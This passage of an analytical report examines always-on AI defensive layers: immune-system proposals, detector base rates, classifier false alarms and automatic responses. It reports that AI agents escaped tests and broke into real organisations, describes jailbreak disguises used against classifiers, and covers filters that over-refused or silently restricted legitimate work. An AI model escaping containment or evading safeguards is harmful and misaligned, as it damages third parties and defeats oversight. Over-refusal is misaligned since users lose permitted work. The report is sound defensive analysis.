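# Can an always-on AI defensive layer avoid becoming the threat it guards against?

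## What an always-on defensive AI layer is and who proposes one

An always-on defensive AI layer is a set of AI systems that run continuously across many machines or institutions, look for threats, and act on them without waiting for a person. The threats include old ones, such as hacking and card fraud, and newer ones, such as orders for dangerous DNA and rogue AI agents. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out tasks with tools, and it is rogue if it acts outside what its developer or operator authorised, whether through error, compromise or aims of its own. Banks and email providers have run small versions of such a layer for years. Since 2025, several writers and research groups have proposed much larger ones that would cover power grids, laboratories and eventually whole populations of AI agents.

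An always-on defensive layer has to monitor almost everything to catch an intruder anywhere, and if it has permission to disconnect an intruder within seconds, it can disconnect a hospital just as fast. Its makers can get it wrong, attackers can take it over, and its owner can abuse it. How serious these risks are depends a great deal on the kind of layer. Proposals are often vague about which kind they mean, so this report describes the parts first.

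### The working parts

A defensive layer has six parts. Sensors record events such as log-ins, network connections, commands and orders for DNA. A detector scores those records by how much they look like a threat. A decision rule determines which action follows from each score and whether a person has to agree first. Permissions allow the layer to act, for example by holding a payment, stopping a program, revoking a password or taking a machine off the network. An update channel carries new detection rules and software to every copy. The owner is the company or agency that sets the decision rule and is responsible when it goes wrong.

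In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a response that involved all six parts. The sensors were the company's security telemetry, the running record of what its servers do. The detector included a language model that separated real signals in this telemetry from the daily noise, and a correlation among several signals raised the alarm. The alarm then went to people, which seems to have been the slow part. The intruders moved through internal systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Staff then used their powers to revoke credentials, rebuild the compromised machines and close the security hole. The update consisted of better detection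 and stricter rules about what may run on the company's clusters. The owner was Hugging Face, which brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to the police.

So Hugging Face used machines for detection and left authority with humans. Most of the argument about defensive layers is about whether humans should keep that authority.

The parts can also fail one at a time. The intruders turned out to be OpenAI's own models, which had got out of an internal test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that in late May one of the company's teams saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The behaviour had been recorded and seen, but no rule triggered a response. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July never understood its significance, and the alert that finally led to an investigation came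 on 19 July. In September, detection worked but the shutdown failed. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring took less than 15 minutes to flag a model that had got online from a training run, but the automatic shutdown did not work. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reported that the agent ran for two and a half hours and that US lawmakers were already pushing for AI kill switches. The automatic shutdown that failed in September was a switch of this kind, and having one would not have helped in May, when nobody had decided to use it.

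### From spam filters to society-wide systems

Existing systems differ in reach (how much they can monitor and act on) and authority (what they may do without approval). Reach and authority tend to increase together, though they don't have to.

The most basic examples are filters that most people already live with. Banks use models to flag suspicious payments within milliseconds, and email providers use similar models to flag phishing. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, treats both as early forms of what he wants to build. Each filter acts on one item at a time inside one institution. A mistake means a declined card or a lost message, and the customer can call to complain.

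Endpoint security software reaches further, because it runs on each laptop and server in an organisation, watches what programs do and can stop them. One vendor may run it on machines belonging to thousands of customers. AI has begun to write the software's detection rules as well as apply them. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, describes a system by the security company CrowdStrike in which defending agents watch through CrowdStrike's sensors, generate candidate detections, validate them and promote the ones that pass. The agents practise against an attacking model on a simulated copy of NVIDIA's infrastructure. If detections that start this way go out to customers, an AI will be supplying part of the software's updates.

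Agents that repair code have a different kind of authority because they change what they protect. Nouri notes that a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, showed AI systems finding and patching software flaws automatically. Commercial products may scan the same code but differ in who changes it. Palo Alto Networks sells a service that finds flaws and recommends fixes, according to Bomey and Sabin (2026) in *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI*, while SecurityBrief reports that CrowdStrike's agents identify, prioritise and remediate flaws.

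Some defensive AI watches other AI agents. In September 2026 NVIDIA released a platform that, in the company's words, "traces all actions" by agents running on its Vera processors and quarantines those that try to leave their boundaries "in milliseconds". No person can review a decision at that speed. The figure is also only a promise about speed, and doesn't measure how often the system quarantines the right agent. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia says new tool can contain rogue AI agents in "milliseconds"*, points out that NVIDIA has resisted calls to slow AI development, and that using AI to monitor AI requires more of the chips NVIDIA sells. That commercial interest doesn't make the product bad, but it is a reason to wait for measurements.

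The most far-reaching systems would cover many institutions or countries at once and act on people as well as programs. Nobody has built one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the programmer Vitalik Buterin discussed permanent surveillance and defensive technology well before the current proposals. The hardest question is still who could be trusted with such a system.

### Three proposals

All three proposals below use the language of the immune system. The comparison is also useful because immune systems can attack their own bodies, which people who use it don't always discuss. Here, autoimmune failure means harm that a defender does to what it protects through its own operation, correct or mistaken, even without an attacker.

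Ali Nouri proposed a "digital immune system" to US policymakers in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in August 2025. He says American policy has relied on denying chips to adversaries and urging developers to build safe models. He thinks both measures can be bypassed, because China is building its own hardware and anyone can copy an open model and retune it. He also wants developers to train models on records of normal activity and of known attacks, so that the models recognise departures from normal and contain them "before humans even know something is wrong". A model trained on a power grid's readings would flag hidden code running at a substation. Another, inside a DNA synthesis pipeline, would compare every order with a database of pathogen fragments and halt production if it found a toxin gene or an unusual combination. A third would detect fake images and coordinated bots before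 they spread, though he concedes that today's detection tools are not keeping up with them.

The essay gives no threshold for acting, no tolerable error rate and no owner for the models. Nouri doesn't explain why the model only flags problems in the grid example but halts the order in the DNA example, even though the consequences of an error differ. Wrongly halting an order delays a laboratory by some days, while wrongly disconnecting a substation cuts off a town's electricity. "Unusual combinations" is also an awkward trigger in a field where people design new proteins. Nouri is firmer about protecting the models themselves. He wants hired attackers to probe them, strict checks on their supply chain, and a coalition of standards bodies, security agencies and industry groups to test them. That coalition is the closest the essay comes to naming an owner, but it would only vouch for the tools,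 not run them or take responsibility for their mistakes.

The *AI Immune System (AIS)*, promoted by the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter of the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), is far more ambitious and has four levels. Edge sensors monitor AI agents' behaviour logs and resource use. "Local guardians" isolate or throttle processes. Regional hubs settle wider cases by agreement among thousands of monitoring nodes, in one to three seconds, even if some nodes are compromised. A "global nervous net" pools threat patterns and updates policy. The whole chain, in which AI systems monitor one another, is meant to detect and neutralise a dangerous agent within 15 to 30 seconds. It would also cover catastrophic actions that humans carry out through AI.

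Unlike Nouri, the chapter proposes graduated responses: dialogue first, then restriction, then isolation, then human judgment as the threat grows more severe. This is hard to reconcile with its 30-second target. The chapter's argument for automation is that trouble spreads between agents in seconds and humans notice ten minutes later. If the most severe cases wait for a person, the response will miss the target by a wide margin. If the system isolates first, the person is reviewing a decision that has already taken effect. Either design could be reasonable, but they give the system very different amounts of authority, and the proposal does not choose between them. Its roadmap is closer to the second. Humans make the decisions in 2026 and 2027, the system handles known threats by itself from 2027 to 2032, and by 2032–2035 it runs with near-full autonomy and also looks for "ethical deviation".

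The ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter holds that standards for judging deviation will not last if humans impose them, because AI systems learn to get round them. It says more durable standards could emerge from the interaction of many intelligences. It reasons that every member of a society of AIs has an interest in stability and its own survival, whatever else it wants, so norms tied to those interests would last. Such norms might last, but it is much less clear that they would be good for people, since they would not be based on human survival. The chapter's programme includes separate work to "improve the odds" that humanity will find the result acceptable. The proposal names nobody with the right to overrule the system. The first test is more modest. Contestants read logs of AI agents handling insurance assessments and try to spot collusion, under standards that humans wrote.

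Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, put the defence inside the agent. They argue that guardrails at the perimeter have no access to an agent's reasoning, and that training an agent to have good values does not help once an attacker has planted false entries in its memory. Their design has six levels. The lowest is hardware that proves an agent's identity, and above it is a barrier that blocks certain operations in advance. The third level applies fast fixed rules, and the fourth generates new defences, which they call vaccines, when the agent meets an unfamiliar attack. The top two levels audit dealings between agents and distribute vaccines. Some vaccines are ordinary rules, such as a list of permitted tools, while others alter the model itself. For example, the defender can add a fixed "steering vector" *s* to the model's internal state *h* at a chosen layer,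 changing it to *h* + α*s*, where α sets how strongly the 
model is pushed away from harmful reasoning.

This is the only one of the three proposals with a number for autoimmune failure. Before a vaccine goes live, a simulator runs it against a collection of harmless agent behaviour and computes its Autoimmunity Rate:

AIR = harmless actions the vaccine blocks ÷ all harmless actions tested

The vaccine passes if its rate of wrongful blocks is below a tolerance that Shen and colleagues put at typically 1 to 5 per cent, and if the agent's reasoning stays about as consistent with its goal as before. Because agents work in long chains of steps, even these rates would disrupt many harmless tasks. If errors are independent, an agent doing a 100-step task would run into at least one wrongful block about 63 per cent of the time at a rate of 1 per cent, and almost every time at 5 per cent. The procedure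 also sends an approved vaccine to other agents before monitoring how well it works. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they have run no large-scale experiments, have no formal method for choosing the tolerance, and leave unresolved who is responsible when an agent's defences stop a legitimate operation.

### The case for defence at machine speed

Despite these gaps, the proposals address a real problem. The Hugging Face intruders carried out tens of thousands of automated actions. The company's staff used AI agents to analyze the log of more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, a job that Hugging Face estimates would usually take days. OpenAI concluded that safeguards have to "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

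The second argument is that developers can't supervise every model. A developer can monitor the models it runs on its own servers, but not a model whose weights anyone can download, and fine-tuning can remove the caution it was trained to have. Nouri made this point in 2025, and a year later OpenAI expected that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon match the abilities of those in the July incident. If so, some of the defence has to be in the systems under attack, because no one is monitoring the model at the source.

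The rest of the case comes from the disclosures of July 2026. After OpenAI disclosed its incidents, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, about one in 23,500, a model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations in all. The earliest cases dated from April. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) notes that the two companies' incidents were not equally grave. The causes also differed, since OpenAI's models broke through their isolation, whereas Anthropic's had been told they had no internet access when a misconfiguration had left it open. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's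 National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped unlike failures together, but he added, "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored". By late September, Bomey reported, the companies and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour by frontier models.

This is good evidence for monitoring AI agents continuously and for having AI do much of the monitoring, but weaker evidence for giving a defender broad authority. OpenAI and Anthropic already had the authority to stop their own test runs. They needed to notice the problem sooner and to have a working way to stop the runs, neither of which requires power over anyone else's machines. AI helped Hugging Face, which was affected, most with detection and analysis, while people made the decisions.

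The Hugging Face case also includes a small example of a defence hindering a victim. The company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety guardrails blocked them. Their requests were full of real attack material, and the guardrails could not tell an incident responder from an attacker. The attackers had no such rules to comply with. Guardrails like these are a small-scale defensive layer, and this one produced a false positive, an alarm raised on something harmless. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model running on its own servers, and did not treat the episode as an argument against guardrails.

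### Watching and hardening

The discussion so far has mostly concerned defences that observe behaviour, estimate whether it is hostile, and act on that estimate. The other way to defend is hardening, which removes weaknesses in advance without having to judge who is hostile. Locks and software patches are both examples of hardening.

NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* gives a fair picture of what this involves for AI agents. The agent works in a separate workspace whose network connections are off unless someone has allowed them. Passwords and keys stay outside the agent's process, so a hijacked agent has none to leak. Any action that changes something needs a person's approval, which reintroduces judgment, though by a human. Shen and colleagues' barrier level works on the same principle, and they distinguish it from the levels above because it doesn't try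 to sort "self" from "non-self".

Hardening has drawbacks. A network that is closed by default also shuts out honest users, but they find this out on the first day and can ask for an exception, whereas a detector misfires without warning, possibly in many places at once. Hardening can also fail. OpenAI had isolated its test environment, but its models got out through a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is available, so the company needed monitoring as a backup. Anthropic's incidents show a need for better hardening, because the path to the internet had been left open. The company's list of what might have prevented them includes both a proper check of the network paths and live monitoring. OpenAI has responded by tightening its sandboxes and internet access and using much more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning.

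Some systems, such as agents that repair code, belong partly to both categories. Such an agent hardens software, and the finished patch doesn't involve judging anyone, but the agent needs permission to alter working software, and a bad repair can break it.

All this changes what a proposed layer should have to beat. Its advocates tend to compare it with having no defence, and nearly anything wins that comparison. A harder rival is the same money and effort spent on hardening, plus a detector that alerts people and can do little else. Against that rival the question becomes: under what conditions does the layer prevent more harm than it causes or makes possible? Over a given period it passes if

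harm prevented > harm caused + harm made possible

where each term counts only what the layer adds to the rival. Harm prevented is the damage from attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and it depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning how much a defender must spend to offset an attacker's spending. Harm caused is the number of wrongful actions and faulty updates, each weighted by its cost. Harm made possible is the chance that someone captures or abuses the layer, multiplied by the damage they could do with its powers. Trials and logs can supply decent estimates of the wrongful actions, and rougher ones of the attacks prevented. For capture and abuse there may be no record at all until the first disaster, so the better guide there is the list of things the layer has permission to do.

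## Detection: why most alarms are false when threats are rare

A detector can either compare events with known hostile patterns (signature detection) or learn what is normal for a user, machine or agent and flag departures from it (anomaly detection). Stefan Axelsson (2000) uses these terms in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He was writing about small networks of Unix workstations, but the distinction and his base-rate arithmetic also apply to AI agents.

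Signature detection is quick and good at catching known attacks, but it misses new ones. A narrow signature also misses small variations on a known attack, while a broad one catches them but flags more harmless activity. Anomaly detection can catch new attacks, or an employee misusing legitimate access. It misses attacks that look like ordinary work, and a patient attacker can introduce hostile behaviour so gradually that the system learns to treat it as normal. It also tends to raise more false alarms, since most unusual behaviour is harmless.

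Researchers suggested combining the two methods early on, and Nouri's digital immune system would do so. AI classifiers, which are models trained to sort text or behaviour into harmful and harmless, fall between the two. They learn from examples of known harm but can recognise variations that nobody wrote down. Whatever the method, someone has to choose the score at which the detector raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless events.

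### The base-rate calculation

How many alarms are real depends on three numbers. The base rate *b* is the share of all events that are real threats. The detection rate *d* is the share of threats that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate *f* is the share of harmless events that raise one. Among *N* events there will be *Nbd* true alarms and *N*(1 − *b*)*f* false ones. Precision, the share of alarms that point to real threats, is the true alarms divided by all alarms:

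precision = *bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Bayes' theorem is the rule for working out how likely a cause is once its effect has appeared. People often confuse precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, with the detection rate. They assume that if a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks, an alarm is 99 per cent likely to be an attack. Axelsson illustrates the mistake with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99 per cent of the time for both sick and healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

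Suppose, for illustration, that a defensive layer watches a billion agent actions a day, of which 1,000 are hostile. The detector catches 99 per cent of the hostile actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Each day it raises 990 true alarms and about a million false ones, so roughly one alarm in a thousand is real. Catching every hostile action would add only ten true alarms a day, while halving the false-positive rate would remove about half a million false ones.

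Still, an alarm is informative, because it raises the chance that a given action was hostile from one in a million to about one in a thousand. That justifies a closer look, but it is weak grounds for disconnecting something, especially if a mistaken disconnection would do a lot of harm. The detector is also almost always right when it raises no alarm, but this is little evidence that it works well, since a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.9999 per cent of actions too.

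Axelsson reached the same conclusion with much smaller numbers. He imagined an office with a few dozen computers, a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and gave a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless records, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70 per cent of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, 58 per cent of its alarms would be real. But if it gave a false alarm on one in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real, even if it caught every intrusion. He concluded that a detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks.

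Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests of real detectors. The best signature-based systems came close to meeting it. Several others, including every anomaly detector he had results for, had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. At those rates, between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would have been real. These results are too old to judge a detector built in 2026, but the formula still holds. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching increase in intrusions.

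The base rate for AI agents is uncertain and depends on what one counts. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, there were six break-ins in 141,006 runs. On those runs, the illustrative detector would raise six true alarms and about 141 false ones, a precision of 4 per cent. That is much better than one in a thousand, but the models in these tests were supposed to be hacking something, and the rate in ordinary office work is presumably lower.

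Judging whole runs instead of single actions also gives the detector more evidence about each item and fewer harmless items to misjudge. The alarm at Hugging Face, for example, came from several signals together. Combining signals works less well when a harmless job is strange throughout, because it can produce as many suspicious signals as an attack.

### What a second detector adds

An obvious remedy is to have a second detector check each alarm. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one detector does not make a mistake by the other more likely. It then confirms 980 of the 990 true alarms in the illustration and about 1,000 of the million false ones. About half of the remaining alarms are now real, but ten more attacks are missed each day.

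Now suppose that the second detector disagrees with the first about nine false alarms in ten and repeats the rest. Even this much disagreement leaves about 100,000 false alarms, and people would have to look through about a hundred of them for every real alarm.

Some overlap is hard to avoid. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their own systems, and a good tester behaves like an attacker. Any detector that looks only at behaviour is likely to flag the tester, so adding more such detectors would help little. A list of authorised tests would identify the tester. A useful second check therefore needs information the first one lacked, and using a different model to read the same logs may not be enough.

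Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, offer some evidence on this from Anthropic, where they built a two-stage filter against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe, which is a simple weighted sum of the numbers the AI model computes internally as it writes, screens every exchange. It costs almost nothing to run because the model has already computed those numbers. The probe passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate language model that reads the conversation, and the filter then combines the two scores:

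final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because each one only triggers a closer look. On a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards, the probe's scores matched a text-reading classifier's less closely than two such classifiers' scores matched each other. Pairing the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers. This supports the idea that a different source of information helps. But the comparison used attempted attacks, so it mostly concerns whether the detectors miss the same threats, and they could still raise false alarms on the same harmless inputs.

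The false-alarm results are less impressive than the headline figure. The finished two-stage filter flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic in a month-long trial, compared with 0.38 per cent for the system that Anthropic described a year earlier. However, Cunningham and colleagues also report 0.073 per cent for their own version of the older design and 0.038 per cent for a single classifier that reads the whole exchange. The two-stage filter therefore flags slightly more than the single classifier, but it uses a fortieth of the computation and resists attack better.

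### How often misuse classifiers stop harmless requests

Some of the refused requests really were harmful, and nearly all traffic is harmless, so the refusal rate of 0.05 per cent is a reasonable rough ceiling on the average false-positive rate. That is half the rate in the illustration, but at a billion actions a day it would still mean half a million false alarms.

Average false-alarm rates also hide how unevenly the errors fall. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), the paper that introduced Anthropic's method, reports that its classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26 per cent of those in GPQA, which are much harder. A classifier that most users almost never notice can still interrupt a chemist's work several times a day.

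Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had much stricter filters. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions on average and acknowledges that they would catch harmless requests. The company had decided to block almost everything in biology at first. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 55.56 per cent when refusals counted as failures. Those refusals were false alarms, since the questions came from a test and not from someone planning an attack.

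Anthropic has since reduced false positives considerably. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the rules from which the classifier learns, described benign uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related interventions by about 85 per cent. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users of Fable 5.1, released in September, could see roughly 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model says that its cyber filters were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, because the company wanted a wider safety margin. Most recently, Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 per cent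 fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic considers as strong as before.

These reductions all start from a deliberately high level, and we can't tell from a percentage reduction how many of the remaining blocks are mistaken. Each mistake at least does fairly little harm, because Fable usually passes a blocked request to a weaker model to answer.

Owners also learn about false positives from complaints, but people can complain only about what they notice. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 at first restricted some work on developing advanced AI models without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03 per cent of traffic, and later apologised and made the restriction visible. Owners of a defensive layer that silently slowed down suspicious agents would also hear less about false positives, because the agents' operators might blame the delay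 on something else.

Low precision matters less when an alarm only queues a conversation for human review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude judges each conversation right after responding and gives it a priority score for review. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the method flags 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, those rates would give a precision of about 7 per cent. A system with that precision would be terrible for closing accounts but can be very useful for deciding what people read first. The paper reports that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. One weakness is that the same model answers and judges, so an attacker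 who persuades it to help may also influence its judgment.

### Attackers adapt, and so does normal behaviour

The illustration treated the detection rate as fixed, but a detector that catches 99 per cent of today's attacks may catch far fewer of next month's, because attackers study it and change what they do. Axelsson pointed out that a company selling a detector cannot keep the detector's signatures secret from attackers. In one large evaluation he reviewed, run for DARPA, detection rates fell sharply when the testers used attacks that were new to the detectors.

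The same thing happened to Anthropic's early classifiers, which checked a user's request and the model's answer separately. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who made the request look innocent by scattering pieces of a harmful question through a long computer program, or made the answer look innocent by having the model use code names for chemicals. The team responded with a classifier that reads the request and the answer together. Hired testers had found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts against the old design, and found two in 226,000 against the new one. That is about half the rate, though two cases are too few for much confidence in the exact ratio.

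Disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker, because it answers less well when it has to decode a scrambled question and scramble its answer. In one test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one disguise and 32 per cent with another. The gap between the two is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less. Testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking the final two-stage filter and found one serious weakness, but no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on most harmful questions. Experts outside the testing programme had used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version.

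Blocking a new attack often means flagging more harmless activity. In the summer of 2026, a jailbreak of Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic added a classifier to block the technique. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier succeeds in over 99 per cent of cases. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) notes that it might also cause more false positives. A company spokesperson had already told Fortune to expect this as the classifiers responded to new threats. The improvements later in the year show that developers can bring false alarms back down, but users have to tolerate more of them until then, and attackers may have found another technique by that time.

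Normal behaviour changes too, even when nobody is attacking. Suppose a new agent product comes to account for 1 per cent of the harmless actions in the illustration, and the detector flags half of them as unusual. That would add five million false alarms a day to the existing million. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, and each new model can change how the agents built on it behave, so a record of normal behaviour from spring could be a poor guide by autumn.

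Tests can easily miss false alarms caused by unfamiliar but harmless activity. In the DARPA evaluation, false alarms did not increase when the testers introduced new attacks. Axelsson suspected that this was because they had changed the attacks but not the harmless background traffic. Frequent retraining keeps a detector up to date with new harmless activity, but it also gives an attacker more chances to teach the detector that hostile behaviour is normal. Infrequent retraining reduces that risk but lets false alarms accumulate. It isn't obvious how to escape this trade-off without people checking the training data, and they would face the original problem of judging whether new behaviour is harmless.

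### Why people stop checking

On 2 September 2026 Microsoft's security software began treating ordinary Google search links as malicious. TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware* (2026) reports that the error lasted about seven and a half hours. It affected links in emails and Teams messages, which the Safe Links feature checks when someone clicks on them. Microsoft blamed inaccurate behaviour in its threat detection and did not disclose how many customers it affected. According to Pixel Magazine's *Microsoft Defender está a bloquear links de pesquisa Google legítimos* (2026), copying a link into the browser did not bypass the warning, and administrators' consoles filled with false alerts.

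These false alarms came all at once rather than at a steady rate, because a single wrong classification of something very common triggered them in many organisations. The alerts appeared in both Microsoft Defender and Sentinel, the company's tool for collecting security alerts, so an administrator who checked one against the other would have seen the same mistake apparently confirmed. Anyone dealing with a real malicious link that morning would have had to find it among the false alerts.

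Even without a flood, the workload can be impossible. Spending one minute on each of the million daily alarms in the illustration would take nearly 17,000 hours a day, or more than 2,000 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Each analyst would see a real attack about once every two shifts. An analyst who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99.9 per cent of the time, and would clear alarms faster than colleagues who investigated them.

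People learn to ignore alarms when many of them are false. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security when he wrote, so he drew on studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators lose all faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. This evidence is indirect, and a security analyst with good tools may be more patient than a paper mill operator, but far more than half of the alarms from the detectors discussed here would be false. Axelsson also mentions advice to intruders, dating back to at least 1948, to break in during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms and are more likely to ignore a real one.

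Alarms affect the behavior of users as well as guards. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. People who switch to an unmonitored service take their activity out of the detector's reach, and there is no reason to think only harmless users leave.

One response is to wait. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes that acting on every signal is expensive when intruders are rare, while ignoring every signal makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies, under which the defender can delay acting on a signal. More evidence may arrive in the meantime, which should make the decision more accurate. Waiting conflicts with the argument for machine speed, because the ALIGN chapter's 30-second target leaves little time for a second signal and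 NVIDIA's millisecond timescale leaves almost none.

### Would better models solve the problem?

The best reply to this argument is that false alarms come from weak detectors, and detectors are improving quickly. Sharma and colleagues provide some support for this reply. They found that larger classifiers generally made fewer false alarms on chemistry questions when resistance to attack was held constant, which suggests that many of the false alarms came from a limited understanding of chemistry.

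The formula shows how much improvement it would take. Rearranged for the false-positive rate, with *p* as the precision one wants, it becomes:

*f* = *bd*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *b*))

The false-positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate for half of all alarms to be real, and about a ninth of the base rate for nine in ten to be real. The table gives the highest tolerable false-positive rate for a detector that catches 99 per cent of threats.

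| Base rate | Half of alarms real | Nine in ten alarms real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,000 |
| 1 in 23,500 (Anthropic's test runs) | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 210,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 (Axelsson's office) | 1 in 51,000 | 1 in 450,000 |
| 1 in 1 million (the illustration) | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 9 million |

Cunningham and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000. If one event in 1,000 is hostile, that rate is low enough for half of alarms to be real. If only one in a million is hostile, the rate would have to be about 500 times lower for half of alarms to be real, and about 4,500 times lower for nine in ten. The requirement is even harder to meet in biosecurity, where attacks are so rare that false alarms are a central difficulty for air sensors such as the American BioWatch network and for the screening of DNA orders.

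The remaining 500-fold gap might still be closed. The rate fell from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent in one year, a factor of between seven and eight, and about three more improvements of that size would be enough. But those two figures come from different systems. The like-for-like fall, from 0.073 to 0.05 per cent, was a factor of only 1.5, and closing the gap would take about 15 improvements of that size. The true pace is probably somewhere between the two, and nobody knows how long it can last.

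Some errors would remain however much the model improved, because its input doesn't contain the information needed to avoid them. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, whose developers isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with that work might read exactly the same whether it came from a pharmacologist or a poisoner. Anthropic expects that some false positives will "inevitably remain", partly because it chooses to keep a safety margin.

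It is also hard to prove that a detector has reached the required level. If testers run it on *n* harmless actions and see no false alarms, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true false-alarm rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To show at that confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they need about three million harmless actions without a false alarm. They also need to be sure that the actions were harmless. Three million actions from real traffic with a base rate of one in a million would include about three hostile ones, which the testers would have to find without relying on the detector they were testing. Attackers and ordinary users might also change their behaviour before the test was finished.

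It may be easier to raise the base rate than to keep lowering the false-positive rate. Suppose that all the hostile actions in the illustration involve passwords or other credentials, and that only 1 per cent of all actions do. If the same detector watches only those, it raises about 10,000 false alarms a day instead of a million, and its precision rises from 0.1 to 9 per cent. Anthropic's verification programmes for biologists and security professionals take a related approach by adding information about who is asking. The weakness of watching fewer actions is that attackers who learn which ones the layer ignores will try to use those to do damage.

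## Automatic response: how a defender harms what it protects

The damage from a false positive depends on what the defensive layer does after the alarm. A false positive does almost no harm if the layer only logs it, but it can close a hospital's emergency room if the layer acts on it. The table lists the possible responses roughly from least to most harmful.

| Action | Effect on a harmless target | How the owner can undo it |
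|---|---|---|
| Log the event or alert a person | Some loss of privacy | Nothing to undo |
| Slow the target down or ask it for more proof | A delay | Lift the limit |
| Block one action, such as a payment | The action fails | Repeat the action, if it is not too late |
| Isolate a file or machine, or suspend an account | Its work stops, along with anything that depends on it | Reconnect it, if the owner can still reach it |
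| Shut down a whole system | Everything on it stops, and unsaved work is lost | Restart and check it, which may take days |
| Delete or rewrite files | Loss of data or working software | Restore a backup, if there is one |
| Strike back at the apparent source of an attack | Damage to somebody else's property | Usually impossible from outside |

The order is rough because the harm also depends on the target. Disconnecting a substation's controls could do more damage than deleting every file on a laptop. Undoing an action also doesn't always undo its effects. A hospital can reconnect its computers after an hour, but by then patients will have waited or gone elsewhere. Striking back comes last because attackers often work through hijacked machines, so a counter-attack may well hit another victim. Shen and colleagues allow their vaccines four responses, none of which deletes anything or strikes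 back: let an action pass, raise an alert, quarantine or block.

### When acting is worth it

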